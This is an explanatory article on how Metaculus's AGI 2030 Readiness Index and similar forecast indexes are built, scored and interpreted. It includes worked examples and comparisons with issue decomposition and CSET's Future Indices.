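# Forecast indexes of readiness for transformative AI: how they are built, why they move and what they tell decision makers

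## Forecasting questions and the idea of an index

A forecast index is a single number that combines a crowd's probabilities for several future events. It is used to track something too broad to forecast directly, such as how well prepared the world will be for advanced artificial intelligence. The main example is the AGI 2030 Readiness Index, which the online forecasting platform Metaculus launched in January 2025. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI system that matches people across most cognitive work. The index is calculated from forecasts on eight questions about the state of the world around the start of 2030, and its score can range from -100 to 100.

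### Forecasting questions and how they resolve

A forecasting question is a question about a future event, with written rules and a date for deciding the answer. Metaculus, which went online in 2016, publishes such questions on subjects from epidemics to elections, and anyone can sign up and enter a probability. Unlike traders in a prediction market, users stake no money. They enter what they expect to happen, whereas an opinion poll records what people would like to happen. Once the answer is known, Metaculus scores forecasters under rules that reward them for entering the probability they actually believe.

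To resolve a question is to settle it officially. Only Metaculus's administrators can do this, and according to Metaculus's *FAQ* they go by the text of the resolution criteria, not the background material. A yes-or-no question normally resolves as Yes or No. If nobody can establish what happened, the administrators resolve it as Ambiguous, as they did when the evidence left it unclear whether at least 100 Russian troops had entered Kyiv in 2022. If the facts are clear but the criteria don't fit them, the administrators annul the question. Metaculus gives the example of a question on whether Russia would order a "general mobilization" by the start of 2023. Russia ordered a partial one, which the criteria did not adequately cover. Questions about AI policy could run into the same problem because half-measures are common there. A law may bind only some companies, for example, or a treaty may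 lack important signatories.

Metaculus combines the individual forecasts on a question into a single probability, the community prediction. It is a median, so one extreme forecast moves it very little, and it gives more weight to recent forecasts. Metaculus keeps only the latest forecast from each user, numbers these from the oldest (1) to the newest (N), and gives forecast number n a weight proportional to e^√n. On a question with 51 forecasters, the seven newest forecasts have about 45% of the total weight. As a rule of thumb, about √N people, or roughly seven in this example, have to enter or update a forecast before the community prediction changes substantially.

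The community prediction can also move because forecasters join or leave, even if nobody changes their mind. In an example from the *FAQ*, which leaves out the recency weights for simplicity, Alex forecasts 80% and Bailey 60%, for a community prediction of 70%. Cedar joins on the second day with 20%, and the median drops to 60%. Bailey withdraws after the third day, and the median falls to 50%, 20 points below where it started. Forecasters can also drop out without meaning to, because by default a forecast lapses after a tenth of the question's lifetime unless they renew it. On a five-year question, a forecast lasts six months.

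### How far to trust the crowd

Forecasters are calibrated if the events to which they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* cites the site's public track record as evidence that the community prediction is well calibrated. But forecasts can be calibrated without being informative. If 30% of all questions resolve as Yes, someone who entered 30% every time would be perfectly calibrated but would give no indication of which questions were more likely to resolve as Yes.

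The Brier score, a stricter test, is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, with Yes counting as 1 and No as 0. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. The community prediction scored 0.108 on questions that resolved in 2021. It also outperformed most individuals in the yearly contest that Metaculus runs with the blog Astral Codex Ten, reaching the 99.5th percentile in 2023 and the 97.7th in 2024.

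This is a good record, and a reason to take a community prediction seriously on questions similar to those in it. It is weaker evidence about questions that resolve in 2030, because a ten-year-old platform has resolved comparatively few five-year questions. Calibration also has to be judged across many forecasts, so no single resolution can show that an 11% forecast was right or wrong.

Metaculus leaves bots out of the community prediction by default, so a score computed from community predictions summarizes what people think. It may no longer be the best forecast available. Scott Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, such as who will win the next election.

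### AGI, transformative AI and readiness

A forecasting question needs a more precise definition of AGI than the general description above. Metaculus runs one question on the first "weakly general" AI system and another on the first general AI system, and in mid-2026 its community's median dates for the two were September 2027 and November 2030. The deadline for being ready "for AGI" can therefore differ by about three years depending on the definition. Both dates are also very uncertain. For the later one, the middle half of the crowd's probability ran from March 2028 to October 2036. The readiness index takes an arrival in 2030 as its premise, which is reasonable as a central guess but not as a firm prediction.

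Transformative AI is AI whose effects on society are as large as those of the industrial revolution. The term describes the results of AI, whereas AGI describes what a system can do. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates the abilities of AI systems, asked about abilities and effects separately in a pilot study with experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts). In one set of questions, about the technology, it asked whether AI progress would become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. In another, about society, it asked whether such a speed-up would lead to extreme effects, such as world energy consumption doubling or halving within a single year. A forecaster can think the speed-up likely but the extreme effects unlikely to follow, without contradiction.

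AGI need not be transformative, at least not right away. Regulation, cost or habit could keep a very capable system out of most workplaces for years. Conversely, a system well short of AGI could transform an economy if it were good enough at a few important jobs.

Readiness, the third concept, is how well laws, institutions and safety practices are prepared for AGI when it arrives, so it is a property of the world around the technology. Metaculus' *AGI Readiness Index*, the page that introduces the index, describes readiness as "societal, technological, and regulatory preparedness". That is a fair description of the subject, but it gives no threshold for sufficient preparedness and no unit for measuring it.

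### Too narrow or too vague

Readiness is hard to forecast because it has no threshold. The question "Will we be ready for AGI?" cannot resolve, because two well-informed people could look at the same world in 2030 and give opposite answers without either being mistaken. Metaculus' standard solution is to ask about something measurable instead. Its *FAQ* rejects "When will the United States collapse?" as a poor question and suggests asking about the country's score in the 2050 edition of *Freedom in the World*, a published rating. That question can resolve, but a reader worried about collapse may not find a rating very useful.

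How vague a forecasting question can be depends partly on the forum. The *Long list of AI questions*, which includes recommendations for the funder Open Philanthropy, separates questions suitable for a forecasting tournament from those that nobody could resolve with reasonable effort. It acknowledges that the boundary is "fairly arbitrary", because fewer of the questions would suit Metaculus, which demands rigour, than Manifold Markets, which is more permissive. Readiness for AGI is too vague to resolve on almost any forum.

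Other questions have the opposite fault of being precise but too narrow to show on their own whether the world is ready for AGI. One example is Metaculus' *Will every frontier AI lab collaborate with at least one other*, which is among the readiness index's component questions, the forecasting questions that feed an index. It concerns whether, on January 1, 2030, each of the leading AI developers is working with at least one other on safety or on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The community prediction stood at 11%, with 51 forecasters. The question has some bearing on readiness, but one developer that doesn't collaborate would make the answer No even if all the others shared their safety research freely, and a few token projects could be enough for a Yes.

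In an autumn 2024 post on what Metaculus planned to build next, Sylvain Chevalier, of Metaculus, argued that attempts to turn a large concern into a forecasting question usually produce one that is "too narrow to provide useful answers" or too loosely defined for anyone to forecast. Chevalier's examples were whether the European Union will be thriving in 2030 and whether AGI will exist by 2040. Chevalier proposed a forecasting index, which weights and combines a set of related, precise questions about the world in a given year into one figure. Anyone can inspect both the questions and the arithmetic.

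The index author, a person or group, makes the choices that the vague question left open. The author picks the component questions and gives each a weight and a direction. The weight is the question's share of the score, and the direction determines whether a Yes raises or lowers the score. *Announcing Indexes* (Hickman, 2025) explains that the score at any moment is "in some sense a forecast" of where the index will stand once every component question has resolved.

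An index is attractive because forecasters don't have to agree on what readiness means. They only have to answer questions with definite answers. People who disagree about the meaning will still disagree about which questions to include and how to weight them, but readers can see those choices and object to them. Hickman invited such objections, writing that an index without push-back would be a sorry one.

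### Metaculus's indexes since 2024

The idea of breaking a large question into smaller ones predates Chevalier's proposal, and Hickman credits two earlier efforts. The first is a Forecasting Research Institute report on how to identify the questions whose answers would be most informative about a larger question. The second is "issue decomposition", a method from the company Cultivate Labs that the RAND Forecasting Initiative uses. Analysts divide a top-level question into drivers, the drivers into sub-drivers, and the sub-drivers into forecasting questions that serve as signals. An index reverses this process by combining the parts into a single number.

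Participants in a workshop at The Curve in November 2024 drew up the questions for the Metaculus readiness index, and Hickman's launch post followed on 27 January 2025. In an update the next month, Metaculus listed indexes among its "more experimental features" and described the readiness index as its first. Metaculus and the political scientists of Bright Line Watch launched the U.S. Democracy Threat Index in September 2025.

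By July 2026 Metaculus listed three indexes: AI Diffusion with 21 questions, AGI 2030 Readiness with 8 and U.S. Democracy Threat with 40. In its post on the *U.S. Democracy Threat Index*, Metaculus gave 39 questions. The difference is probably due to a fortieth question, on how experts will rate American democracy, which Bright Line Watch includes in its numbering but not in the index.

The AI Diffusion Index is the closest of the three to the idea of transformative AI. It covers how quickly society will take up advances in AI through 2030, whereas the readiness index covers preparation for the technology. Metaculus' AI Diffusion community opened questions on this theme in July 2025, though some may not feed the index. Metaculus' *What percentage of business leaders will describe their deployment of AI* (2025) is about the share who will call that deployment "mature" in 2029. Its estimate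 of 75.4% came from three forecasters. Metaculus' *What percentage of firms will report difficulties hiring for AI-related roles* (2025), also about 2029, had four forecasters and a median of 37%, with the middle half of the probability between 19% and 60%.

Questions like these would pose two difficulties for an index. First, they resolve as percentages, so an index author could not assign a direction to a Yes and would need another rule to convert a figure such as 37% into points on the score. Second, they have only three or four forecasters. The community prediction's record of accuracy comes from far larger groups, and an estimate that one new forecaster could overturn does not deserve the same trust.

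Hickman's post said that two other indexes were coming. Metaculus was working with the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance on an index of China's AI capabilities, and with AI Palace on one named AI for Public Good. Neither is on the July 2026 list, and there is no sign that either opened, though Metaculus lists archived projects separately, so they could have opened and then been archived. The July list is the latest available, and Metaculus may have added or retired an index since.

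## How the AGI 2030 Readiness Index was made and how its score is calculated

The eight questions in the AGI 2030 Readiness Index come from the November 2024 workshop at The Curve, an AI conference, where participants proposed them, debated them and voted on how much each should count. The score combines weights of this kind with the crowd's current forecasts. Metaculus's announcements describe the calculation without giving a formula, but few formulas would fit the description.

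### The workshop at The Curve

The workshop began with a thought experiment. Participants were to assume that AGI would arrive in 2030 and to choose three questions each about the world "right before AGI arrives" for an imaginary oracle that always answers correctly. Because of the limit, they had a reason to leave out questions whose answers they could already guess or whose answers would overlap.

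Participants spent the rest of the session making the suggestions precise and cutting their number. Hickman reports that they disagreed about how likely a Yes was on particular questions. This affected which questions were worth including, because asking the oracle something you think you already know wastes a question. Someone certain that Congress will pass no AI law before 2030 would not ask about one, while someone who puts the chance at 50% might ask about it first.

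They also disagreed about how correlated the questions were, meaning how much the answer to one would help predict the answer to another. The aim was a set of questions as independent as possible. Suppose one question is whether a law will require outside audits of AI developers, and another is whether a developer will release a model that no outsider has evaluated. If the law passes and covers such evaluations, the oracle's answer to the second question adds little to its answer to the first. Even so, the finished index has questions on both subjects, so the participants either thought the overlap was small or accepted it.

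A further disagreement, about what readiness consists of, did not have to be settled. Two people could support the same question for different reasons.

Once all the questions had been proposed, participants criticised and defended them, and then each distributed ten points among them. This vote selected eight questions, two of which tied for first place. One was about legislation requiring transparency, third-party auditing and compliance with responsible scaling policies, which are AI companies' published commitments to adopt stronger safeguards as their models become more capable. The other was about a public list of AI safety incidents.

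Hickman does not say how many people participated or how their points became weights. The obvious rule is to divide each question's points by the total for all eight, so a question with 30 of 200 points would have a weight of 0.15. Hickman also calls the workshop's questions and weights tentative, so Metaculus may have changed some of them before the index opened.

The launch post includes a figure showing what an index would look like. The figure uses the preliminary questions and weights from the workshop, but its data are fake, as noted in the caption. Its score therefore cannot be used as a baseline for judging whether readiness has since improved.

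### The component questions

The table below covers five of the eight questions and omits the weights. Metaculus shows the full list and the weights on the index's live page. The directions in the table are inferred from the questions' wording.

| Subject of the question | Link to the index | Likely effect of a Yes | Latest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation requiring audits, transparency and compliance with responsible scaling policies | Tied for first at the workshop | Raises the score | Missing |
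| A public list of AI safety incidents, maintained by the US government, on January 1, 2030 | Matches the other question that tied for first | Raises the score | 50% (October 2025, 42 forecasters) |
| Release of any frontier model in 2029 without a third-party evaluation of dangerous capabilities | Tagged as part of the index | Lowers the score | 75% (June 2026, 63 forecasters) |
| Every frontier lab collaborating with another on alignment or safety research on January 1, 2030 | Tagged as part of the index | Raises the score | 11% (June 2026, 51 forecasters) |
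| A global-level mechanism for distributing the benefits of AI before January 1, 2030 | Resembles a question that Metaculus announced for the index | Raises the score | 0.5% (October 2025, 33 forecasters) |

The two tagged questions certainly belong to the index. The Metaculus user sandman (2025) asked *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation*. Frontier models are the most capable models of their time. The question opened on 23 January 2025, four days before the launch post, and Metaculus plans to resolve it on 15 January 2030. The community prediction rose from 60% in October 2025 to 75% by June 2026.

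The word "any" makes a Yes fairly easy to reach, because a single release by one developer at any time in 2029 would be enough. One developer can also produce the unfavourable answer on the other tagged question, Metaculus' *Will every frontier AI lab collaborate with at least one other frontier*.

The incident list question is very probably a component of the index, though its page carried no index tag in October 2025. Metaculus' *Will the US government maintain a public list of incidents* (2025) opened on 28 January, the day after the launch post, and its subject matches Hickman's description, but its wording is narrower. A list maintained by a university or another country's government would not count. A US government list that opened in 2026 and closed in 2029 would not count either, because the question is about a single day.

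The index page carried a notice that Metaculus was finalising "one additional index question", on whether there would be a global treaty establishing mechanisms for distributing the benefits of AI before January 2, 2030. This was probably the last of the original eight questions rather than a ninth, since eight had been chosen at the workshop and Metaculus still listed eight in July 2026.

The question that later opened asks about a "global-level mechanism", and its title does not mention a treaty. An arrangement short of a treaty might therefore count, but forecasters gave such a mechanism only a 0.5% chance. Metaculus listed the question as similar to *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause* (2020), in which AABoyles asked whether a single company would promise to share exceptionally large profits from AI. The deadline for that much smaller step was the start of 2025,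 and the question resolved as No.

A question with a forecast of 0.5% fits the workshop's own standard poorly, because few forecasters would use an oracle question on something they are almost certain about. The participants may have been less certain in 2024, or may have thought the subject too important to leave out.

The answer to the legislation question depends heavily on its exact wording. Hickman's summary lists several requirements but doesn't specify whether a law would need to meet all of them, or whether a state law would be enough. Illinois now has a law that comes close. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, requires leading AI companies to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Independent auditors must check whether the companies comply with their own standards.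 If a state law counts, the question could already be close to a Yes. Otherwise, the Illinois law matters mainly as a possible model for Congress.

Metaculus has a related question on whether the federal government will mandate safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029. Its forecast was 34% in June 2026, up from 25% in October 2025. This is only a rough guide to the missing forecast, because an executive order would be enough to resolve the question as Yes and the safety checks need not involve an outside auditor.

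None of the four known wordings includes the workshop's assumption that AGI arrives in 2030, so someone forecasting the incident list has to consider every way the world might look on January 1, 2030, including those in which AGI is still decades away. The questions' dates also fit the phrase "right before AGI arrives" only if AGI comes early in the year. If it came in November 2030, governments and companies would have ten more months to prepare after the questions closed.

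### The formula

The formula needs three inputs for each component question. The probability p is the community prediction, written as a number from 0 to 1. The weight w is the question's share of the score, and the weights of all the questions add up to 1. The direction s is +1 if a Yes raises the score and -1 if a Yes lowers it. The score is then

score = 100 × Σ w · s · (2p − 1)

where Σ means adding up the results for all the questions.

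The term 2p − 1 converts a probability into a number from −1 to 1, so 0% becomes −1, 50% becomes 0 and 100% becomes 1. Multiplying by s reverses the sign on questions where a Yes is bad news. Multiplying by w applies the question's weight, and multiplying by 100 converts the result to the published scale.

The direction has no effect beyond this reversal. An index author could replace the question about a model released without an outside evaluation with a question about whether every model released in 2029 will have had one. If the first has a probability of 75%, the second should have 25%. Before weighting, the first contributes -(2 × 0.75 − 1) with a direction of -1, and the second contributes 2 × 0.25 − 1 with a direction of +1, so both contribute -0.5.

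### An invented example with four questions

The example index below has four questions based on subjects in the real index. All the weights and probabilities are invented, though the probabilities for C and D are close to the June 2026 forecasts.

| Question | Weight | Direction | Probability of Yes | 2p − 1 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. A law requires audits and transparency | 0.4 | +1 | 30% | -0.4 | -16 |
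| B. There is a public incident list | 0.3 | +1 | 60% | 0.2 | +6 |
| C. A developer releases a frontier model without outside evaluation | 0.2 | -1 | 75% | 0.5 | -10 |
| D. All leading labs collaborate on safety | 0.1 | +1 | 10% | -0.8 | -8 |
| **Score** | | | | | **-28** |

Question A lowers the score most, even though the crowd is less sure about it than about D, because a No on A would subtract 40 points and a No on D only 10. With D at 10%, the score has already lost eight of those ten points. B is the only question that raises the score, because it is the only one whose favourable answer is more likely than not.

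The same score can also be calculated from the average chance of a favourable answer. The chances are 30% for A, 60% for B, 25% for C (where No is the favourable answer) and 10% for D. Their average, weighted by each question's importance in the index, is 36%. Doubling 36 and subtracting 100 gives -28. A score of 0 therefore means that the average chance is 50%, not that the world is half ready.

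Even without the real index's weights, we can use the formula to draw a limited conclusion about its score. On the four questions with known forecasts, the chance of a favourable answer is 50% for the incident list, 25% for outside evaluations, 11% for collaboration and 0.5% for sharing the benefits of AI. Whatever the weights, the incident list question adds nothing to the score and the other three lower it. If those forecasts still hold and all four questions belong to the index, the score can be positive only if the legislation question and the three missing questions together raise it by a larger amount.

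### How much of the formula is confirmed

Hickman's launch post confirms the scale from -100 to 100 and the use of weights and directions, and it also describes the score as a weighted average. According to Metaculus (2025), the weight and direction determine whether a higher forecast raises or lowers the index, "and by how much". This fits a formula in which each percentage point on a given question always moves the score by the same amount. In the example, one percentage point on A moves the score by 0.8 points, and one on D moves it by 0.2.

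The term 2p − 1 is an inference, since it does not appear in the launch post or in the introduction on the index page. Metaculus has published its website's code, but the readme file does not cover the index calculation.

A formula that counts a No as 0 instead of -1 would also fit the phrase "weighted average", making the score 100 × Σ w · s · p. The invented example would then score +16 instead of -28. But this version could not use the full scale. Scores in the example could only range from -20 to 80, with the highest requiring a Yes on A, B and D and a No on C. Metaculus's stated range is much easier to explain if every question can add or subtract its full weight, as it can with 2p − 1.

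Anyone can check the inferred formula on the live index page, which shows the current score, the questions and their weights. If the formula is right, applying it to the displayed weights, their directions and the current forecasts should give the same score, apart from rounding.

Metaculus's other indexes do not necessarily use this formula. Metaculus describes the value of its U.S. Democracy Threat Index as the average probability across all the questions, with higher values indicating a greater threat. A zero on that index would mean that forecasters expected none of the events to happen, whereas zero on the readiness index is the midpoint.

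### Why the score equals the expected final score

When every question has resolved, each probability becomes 1 or 0, so each question in the example adds or subtracts its full weight. That is 40 points for A, 30 for B, 20 for C and 10 for D. The expected final score is the average of all possible totals, each counted in proportion to its probability.

Let r be +1 if a question resolves as Yes and −1 if it resolves as No. If Yes has probability p, No has probability 1 − p, so the expected value of r is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is the term in the formula. Question A has a 30% chance of adding 40 points and a 70% chance of subtracting 40, so its expected contribution is 12 − 28 = −16, as shown in the table.

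The same reasoning applies to the whole index because the score is linear, meaning that it is the sum of each question's result multiplied by a fixed number. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the expected contributions of -16, +6, -10 and -8 add up to an expected final score of -28. Hickman can therefore call the current score a forecast of the final one, in the sense that it is the final score's expected value.

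An expected score can be an unlikely or even impossible final score. In the example, the expected score is -28, but the final score can only be a multiple of 20. If the four answers are independent, the most likely final score is -40, with a probability of about 29%. There is a 19% chance of the worst score, -100, and a 22% chance of a positive score.

The answers to real questions probably depend on one another, since a government willing to pass an audit law may also be willing to publish a list of incidents. Such dependence changes the range of likely results but not the expected score. In the example, the probabilities of Yes in the table produce only five possible outcomes if favourable answers always arrive in the same order: the incident list, then the law, then outside evaluation of every model, then collaboration among all the labs.

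| Favourable answers | Probability | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | -100 |
| Incident list only | 30% | -40 |
| Incident list and law | 5% | +40 |
| Incident list, law and evaluations | 15% | +80 |
| All four | 10% | +100 |

The average is still -28, but the chance of the worst score has more than doubled, from 19% to 40%, and the chance of a perfect 100 has risen from less than 0.5% to 10%. Two indexes with the same score can therefore carry very different risks of a bad outcome, and readers cannot tell which case applies from the community predictions on the separate questions.

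A nonlinear score would need more information. An index author might think that an audit law and an incident list are worth much more together than separately, and award a bonus if both exist. Their separate probabilities of 30% and 60% would not be enough to calculate the expected bonus, because the chance of getting both could be anywhere from 0% to 30%, depending on how the two are related. Metaculus would also have to ask forecasters how likely it is that both will exist.

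Because the score is linear, its expected value after a question resolves equals its current value, provided the other forecasts stay the same. If A resolved as Yes, its contribution would go from -16 to +40 and the score would rise from -28 to 28. If A resolved as No, the score would fall to -52. With a 30% chance of Yes and a 70% chance of No, the average of the two scores is -28.

This equality assumes that every question resolves as Yes or No. The launch post gives no rule for a question that Metaculus annuls or resolves as Ambiguous. If administrators annulled B in the example, the choice of rule could change the current score by nearly 15 points. Counting B as zero would make the score -34, while dropping it and increasing the other weights so that they again added up to 1 would make it about -49.

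The score is also an expectation based on the community predictions, and it may not match any typical forecaster's overall view. Suppose an index has two equally weighted questions on which a Yes is good news, ignoring the extra weight that Metaculus gives to recent forecasts. One forecaster enters 10% and 90%, another enters 20% on both, and a third enters 90% and 10%. The median is 20% on each question, so the index is -60. But the three forecasters' personal scores would be 0, -60 and 0, with a median of 0. The real index can't solve this by averaging personal scores, because different numbers of people forecast on its questions and many of them would not have forecast on every one.

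## The case for a single score

Metaculus combines its eight forecasts into a single score rather than leaving readers to weigh them up. A single score hides which questions are going well and which badly. Supporters accept that loss of detail because they think a score makes a subject like readiness easier to work on, argue about and follow over time.

### Working without a definition

An index author can make progress on readiness without defining it, because they only have to judge which events are relevant and how much each one matters. People can often make such judgments about concepts they cannot define. Someone with no definition of a healthy city may still be sure that clean water matters more than the number of parks.

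The participants at The Curve worked this way, but they did not entirely avoid the need for a definition, because the questions and weights of a finished index serve as one. In the four-question example, only the list of questions, with their directions and weights, defines exactly what -28 means.

Working without a definition also saves time. Metaculus drew on the Forecasting Research Institute's conditional trees method, but wanted authors to be able to choose questions quickly and without making conditional forecasts. The weights can come from a careful measure of how informative each question is, or they can be "vibes-based".

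Slower preparation can produce evidence that a quick vote cannot. Foretell's *Issue Campaigns combine stakeholder and crowd judgment to inform complex policy issues* gives an example. Foretell was a crowd-forecasting site run by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Its staff interviewed defence officials, people in industry and academics about the future of relations between the US Department of Defense and Silicon Valley, turned the answers into measurable quantities, and asked the same people to forecast them. Those who expected relations to improve over five years forecast half a billion dollars more in defence contracts for the five big technology companies in 2024 than those who did not. This is some evidence that contract spending tracks what people mean by good relations. The workshop vote offered no such check. Speed matters most when a decision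 is due soon, and an index meant to run for five years could probably have waited a few more months.

### Disagreeing about particulars

A critic of an index can point to the exact question or weight that seems wrong. *Conditional Forecasting As Model Parameterization* argues more generally that correcting a flawed model is much easier than building one. It suggests borrowing someone else's breakdown of a problem and entering your own probabilities.

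An index helps separate disagreements about what matters from disagreements about what will happen, which people can easily confuse when they simply argue about whether the world is "ready". In the example index, one critic might think the incident list (B) more important than the audit law (A) and swap their weights, giving A 0.3 and B 0.4. The score would rise from -28 to -22. Another critic might keep the original weights but lower the chance of a release without outside evaluation (C) from 75% to 50%, which would raise the score to -18. Nothing that happens in 2029 will settle the argument over weights, but the question's resolution will show who was right about C.

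Chevalier compared a bare forecast to a scientific article that gives results without methods, and listed indexes among Metaculus's plans for making the reasoning behind forecasts more transparent. Indexes only partly do this, because readers can see that C takes ten points off the score but not why forecasters think such a release is likely. Chevalier proposed separate tools for collecting forecasters' arguments and the base rates they use (how often similar events have happened).

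Publishing an index's weights lets readers criticize them, but readers may not do so. Metaculus invited readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to disagree with its weights, and the only comment under the announcement is an automatically generated summary. Readers may have criticized the weights elsewhere.

### Seeing a danger before the event

Scott Alexander makes a different argument in Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*. The events that matter most to a democracy, such as a government cancelling elections, either happen or don't. An index that counts only those events can't show the danger growing beforehand, so an earlier warning requires counting less serious things instead. Forecasts can give that warning about the serious events themselves, since a 50% chance of cancelled elections is far more alarming than a 10% chance, even though no government has cancelled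 any yet.

The same reasoning applies to readiness. Suppose none of the four favourable conditions in the example index holds today. An index of present conditions would stay at -100 until a legislature passed the law or a government opened the incident list. If a bill to create the list cleared a committee, and forecasters raised B from 60% to 80%, the forecast index would rise from -28 to -16 at once. The forecast index would fall if a government with a list announced plans to close it, while an index of present conditions would not move until the list was gone.

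Alexander's evidence is the democracy index. Its forecast for 2027–2028 peaked at 47% in November and December 2025, began to fall in mid-December and had settled at 39% when Alexander wrote. Alexander had not found this decline obvious, but thought it made some sense in retrospect, perhaps because November's special elections had passed without trouble or because a grand jury had declined to indict Letitia James, an opponent of President Trump. Nobody can yet check whether the threat fell, because the forecast period has not begun.

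Forecasts on single events are easier to check. *How INFER enhances the connection between hard science and policy* (Tolchard, 2023) describes a success at INFER, the programme that replaced Foretell. By 30 January 2023, its crowd gave a chance of over 90% that Japan would join US restrictions on chip exports to China by 31 March, and Japan joined on the last possible day. INFER also had a failure on a question about monkeypox, when its crowd gave a 30% chance to an event that then happened. In an August 2022 post on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's blog, Zev Burton asked why the crowd had been "trending in the wrong direction". One such result does not show that 30% was a bad forecast, but probabilities can give early warning only of dangers that forecasters notice, and anyone watching this trend would have thought the event was becoming less likely.

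A single score lets forecasters use one number to compare the possible outcomes of a choice. For example, Astral Codex Ten suggests asking what the democracy index will be in 2032 if one candidate or the other wins the 2028 presidential election. With separate forecasts on dozens of questions, readers would have to combine the results themselves.

### Issue decomposition

Cultivate Labs developed issue decomposition, one of the two influences Hickman credits, from techniques that US intelligence analysts use. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022) describes it as a combination of scenario planning and forecasting. Scenario planners imagine several futures and prepare for each, which helps them understand a complex problem but can leave them with too many futures to prepare for. Forecasters can say which future is more likely, but they become less accurate the further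 ahead they look. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock had proposed combining the two approaches by asking clusters of short-term questions whose answers would give an early indication of which future was emerging.

Analysts work down from a top question through drivers and sub-drivers to signals. Drivers are the factors that directly influence the answer, and signals are specific events or measurements that indicate how a driver is developing.

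INFER followed this procedure in 2022 when it asked which countries would lead in AI over the coming decade. Its staff identified three drivers using metrics and methods from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries (INFER, *Who is winning the AI race*, 2022). The table pairs each driver with a signal from the first set of questions, but these pairings are inferred from the subjects.

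| Driver | What it covers | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Academic advances and achievements | China's output of AI research |
| Human capital | The people working in AI | Domestic demand for AI skills |
| Technology | Innovation and development | Number of AI patents in 2022 |

On the technology branch, the analysts moved from technology to innovation and then to patents, which INFER's *New question release* (2022) justifies as a measure of commercially successful innovation. The resulting forecasting question was which country or union would publish the second most AI patents in 2022, according to the OECD. That question is easy to resolve, but each step towards it loses some of the original meaning, because a country can lead in AI without leading in every area of technology and can innovate without patenting much.

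The breakdown also depends on who makes it and which sources they use. Less than six weeks earlier, INFER had divided a closely related question, on whether the United States would keep its competitive advantage in AI, into six factors taken from a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Two of them, microelectronics and the protection of intellectual property, are not among the three drivers in the later version. Tolchard argues that decomposition exposes hidden assumptions like these and gives scientists and policymakers a shared picture of a problem. The two versions support the point about assumptions, since anyone can compare them and ask why microelectronics was left out of the later one.

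Analysts can combine the collected forecasts in a dashboard, a written report or an index, such as a Metaculus index. INFER later became the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which has since closed. Across the programme and its predecessors, 3,433 forecasters submitted about 200,000 forecasts.

### *Future Indices*

Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, worked out a numerical way to recombine forecasts and then deliberately stopped short of a single score. Writing for CSET, they imagined three versions of 2025:

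- **Virtually Integrated:** US-China tensions have eased, and the AI industry is thriving with a global, remote workforce.
- **Domestic & Securitized:** Tensions have risen, the economy has weakened, and the AI industry relies more on defence money.
- **Tense Economic-Security Balance:** Tensions have risen and the AI industry has grown, so security and economic goals keep colliding.

The team broke each scenario into predictors, such as rising US-China tensions, and chose one or more metrics for each predictor. Foretell's crowd then forecast the metrics. The team compared each forecast with a projection from historical data and called the gap the trend departure. A large gap means the crowd expects the metric to differ greatly from what its history suggests.

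Trade between the two countries shows how the calculation works. The crowd forecast $505 billion for 2021, which was $142 billion below the projection. To compare metrics that normally vary by different amounts, the team divided each gap by the projection's confidence interval, the range in which the figure would usually fall. The interval for trade was $156 billion, so the trend departure was 142 / 156, or about 0.9.

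The other three metrics for US-China tensions were Chinese nationals' share of visas for people of extraordinary ability (1.1), unfavourable American views of China (0.5) and Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace (0). The four average 0.6. Weighting trade at a half, the incursions at a tenth and the other two at a fifth each gives 0.8.

Page and colleagues could have combined the predictors in the same way to give each scenario a score. They decided against it because, with so few metrics and predictors, another round of averaging would magnify errors in their selection and weighting without adding enough insight. The scores in the table below, calculated from their figures with equal weights, show how serious this problem could be. A trend that fits a scenario counts as positive, and a trend that contradicts it counts as negative.

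| Predictor | Trend departure | Virtually Integrated | Domestic & Securitized | Tense Economic-Security Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China tensions | 0.6 | -0.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Defence spending on AI research | 0.2 | -0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Commercial spending on AI research | 0.2 | +0.2 | -0.2 | +0.2 |
| Skilled migration | -0.3 | -0.3 | +0.3 | Not used |
| Remote technology work | 5.2 | +5.2 | -5.2 | Not used |
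| **Average** | | **+0.86** | **-0.86** | **+0.33** |

The Virtually Integrated scenario scores well above the other two, although the team had concluded from the same forecasts that the world was moving away from it and towards one of the others. This reversal is due entirely to remote work, which the pandemic had pushed far from its historical trend.

Metaculus's readiness index is partly protected against this. If the formula inferred earlier is right, no question can add or subtract more than its full weight, however surprising the forecast. The index is still exposed to the errors in choosing and weighting questions that worried Page and colleagues, and each error has a larger effect because there are only eight questions.

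CSET later examined the first 16 Foretell metric questions to resolve and found early signs that crowds might be good at spotting departures from a trend. This is encouraging about the forecasts in an index, but it does not show whether averaging them gives a sound overall picture.

### How an index differs from both

The readiness index has no layer of drivers between its subject and its questions. In the example index, the audit law (A) and the release of models without outside evaluation (C) both concern outside scrutiny of developers. Analysts drawing a decomposition would probably put them on one branch and see that it held 60% of the weight, which is easy to miss in a flat list.

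The baseline also differs. Page and colleagues measured forecasts against the historical trend, so zero meant that the crowd expected the trend to continue. On the readiness index, zero means an average 50% chance of a favourable answer. A trend baseline would be hard to construct for this index because most of its questions are about laws and arrangements with little history. But without one, a low score may reflect a long-standing, well-known problem.

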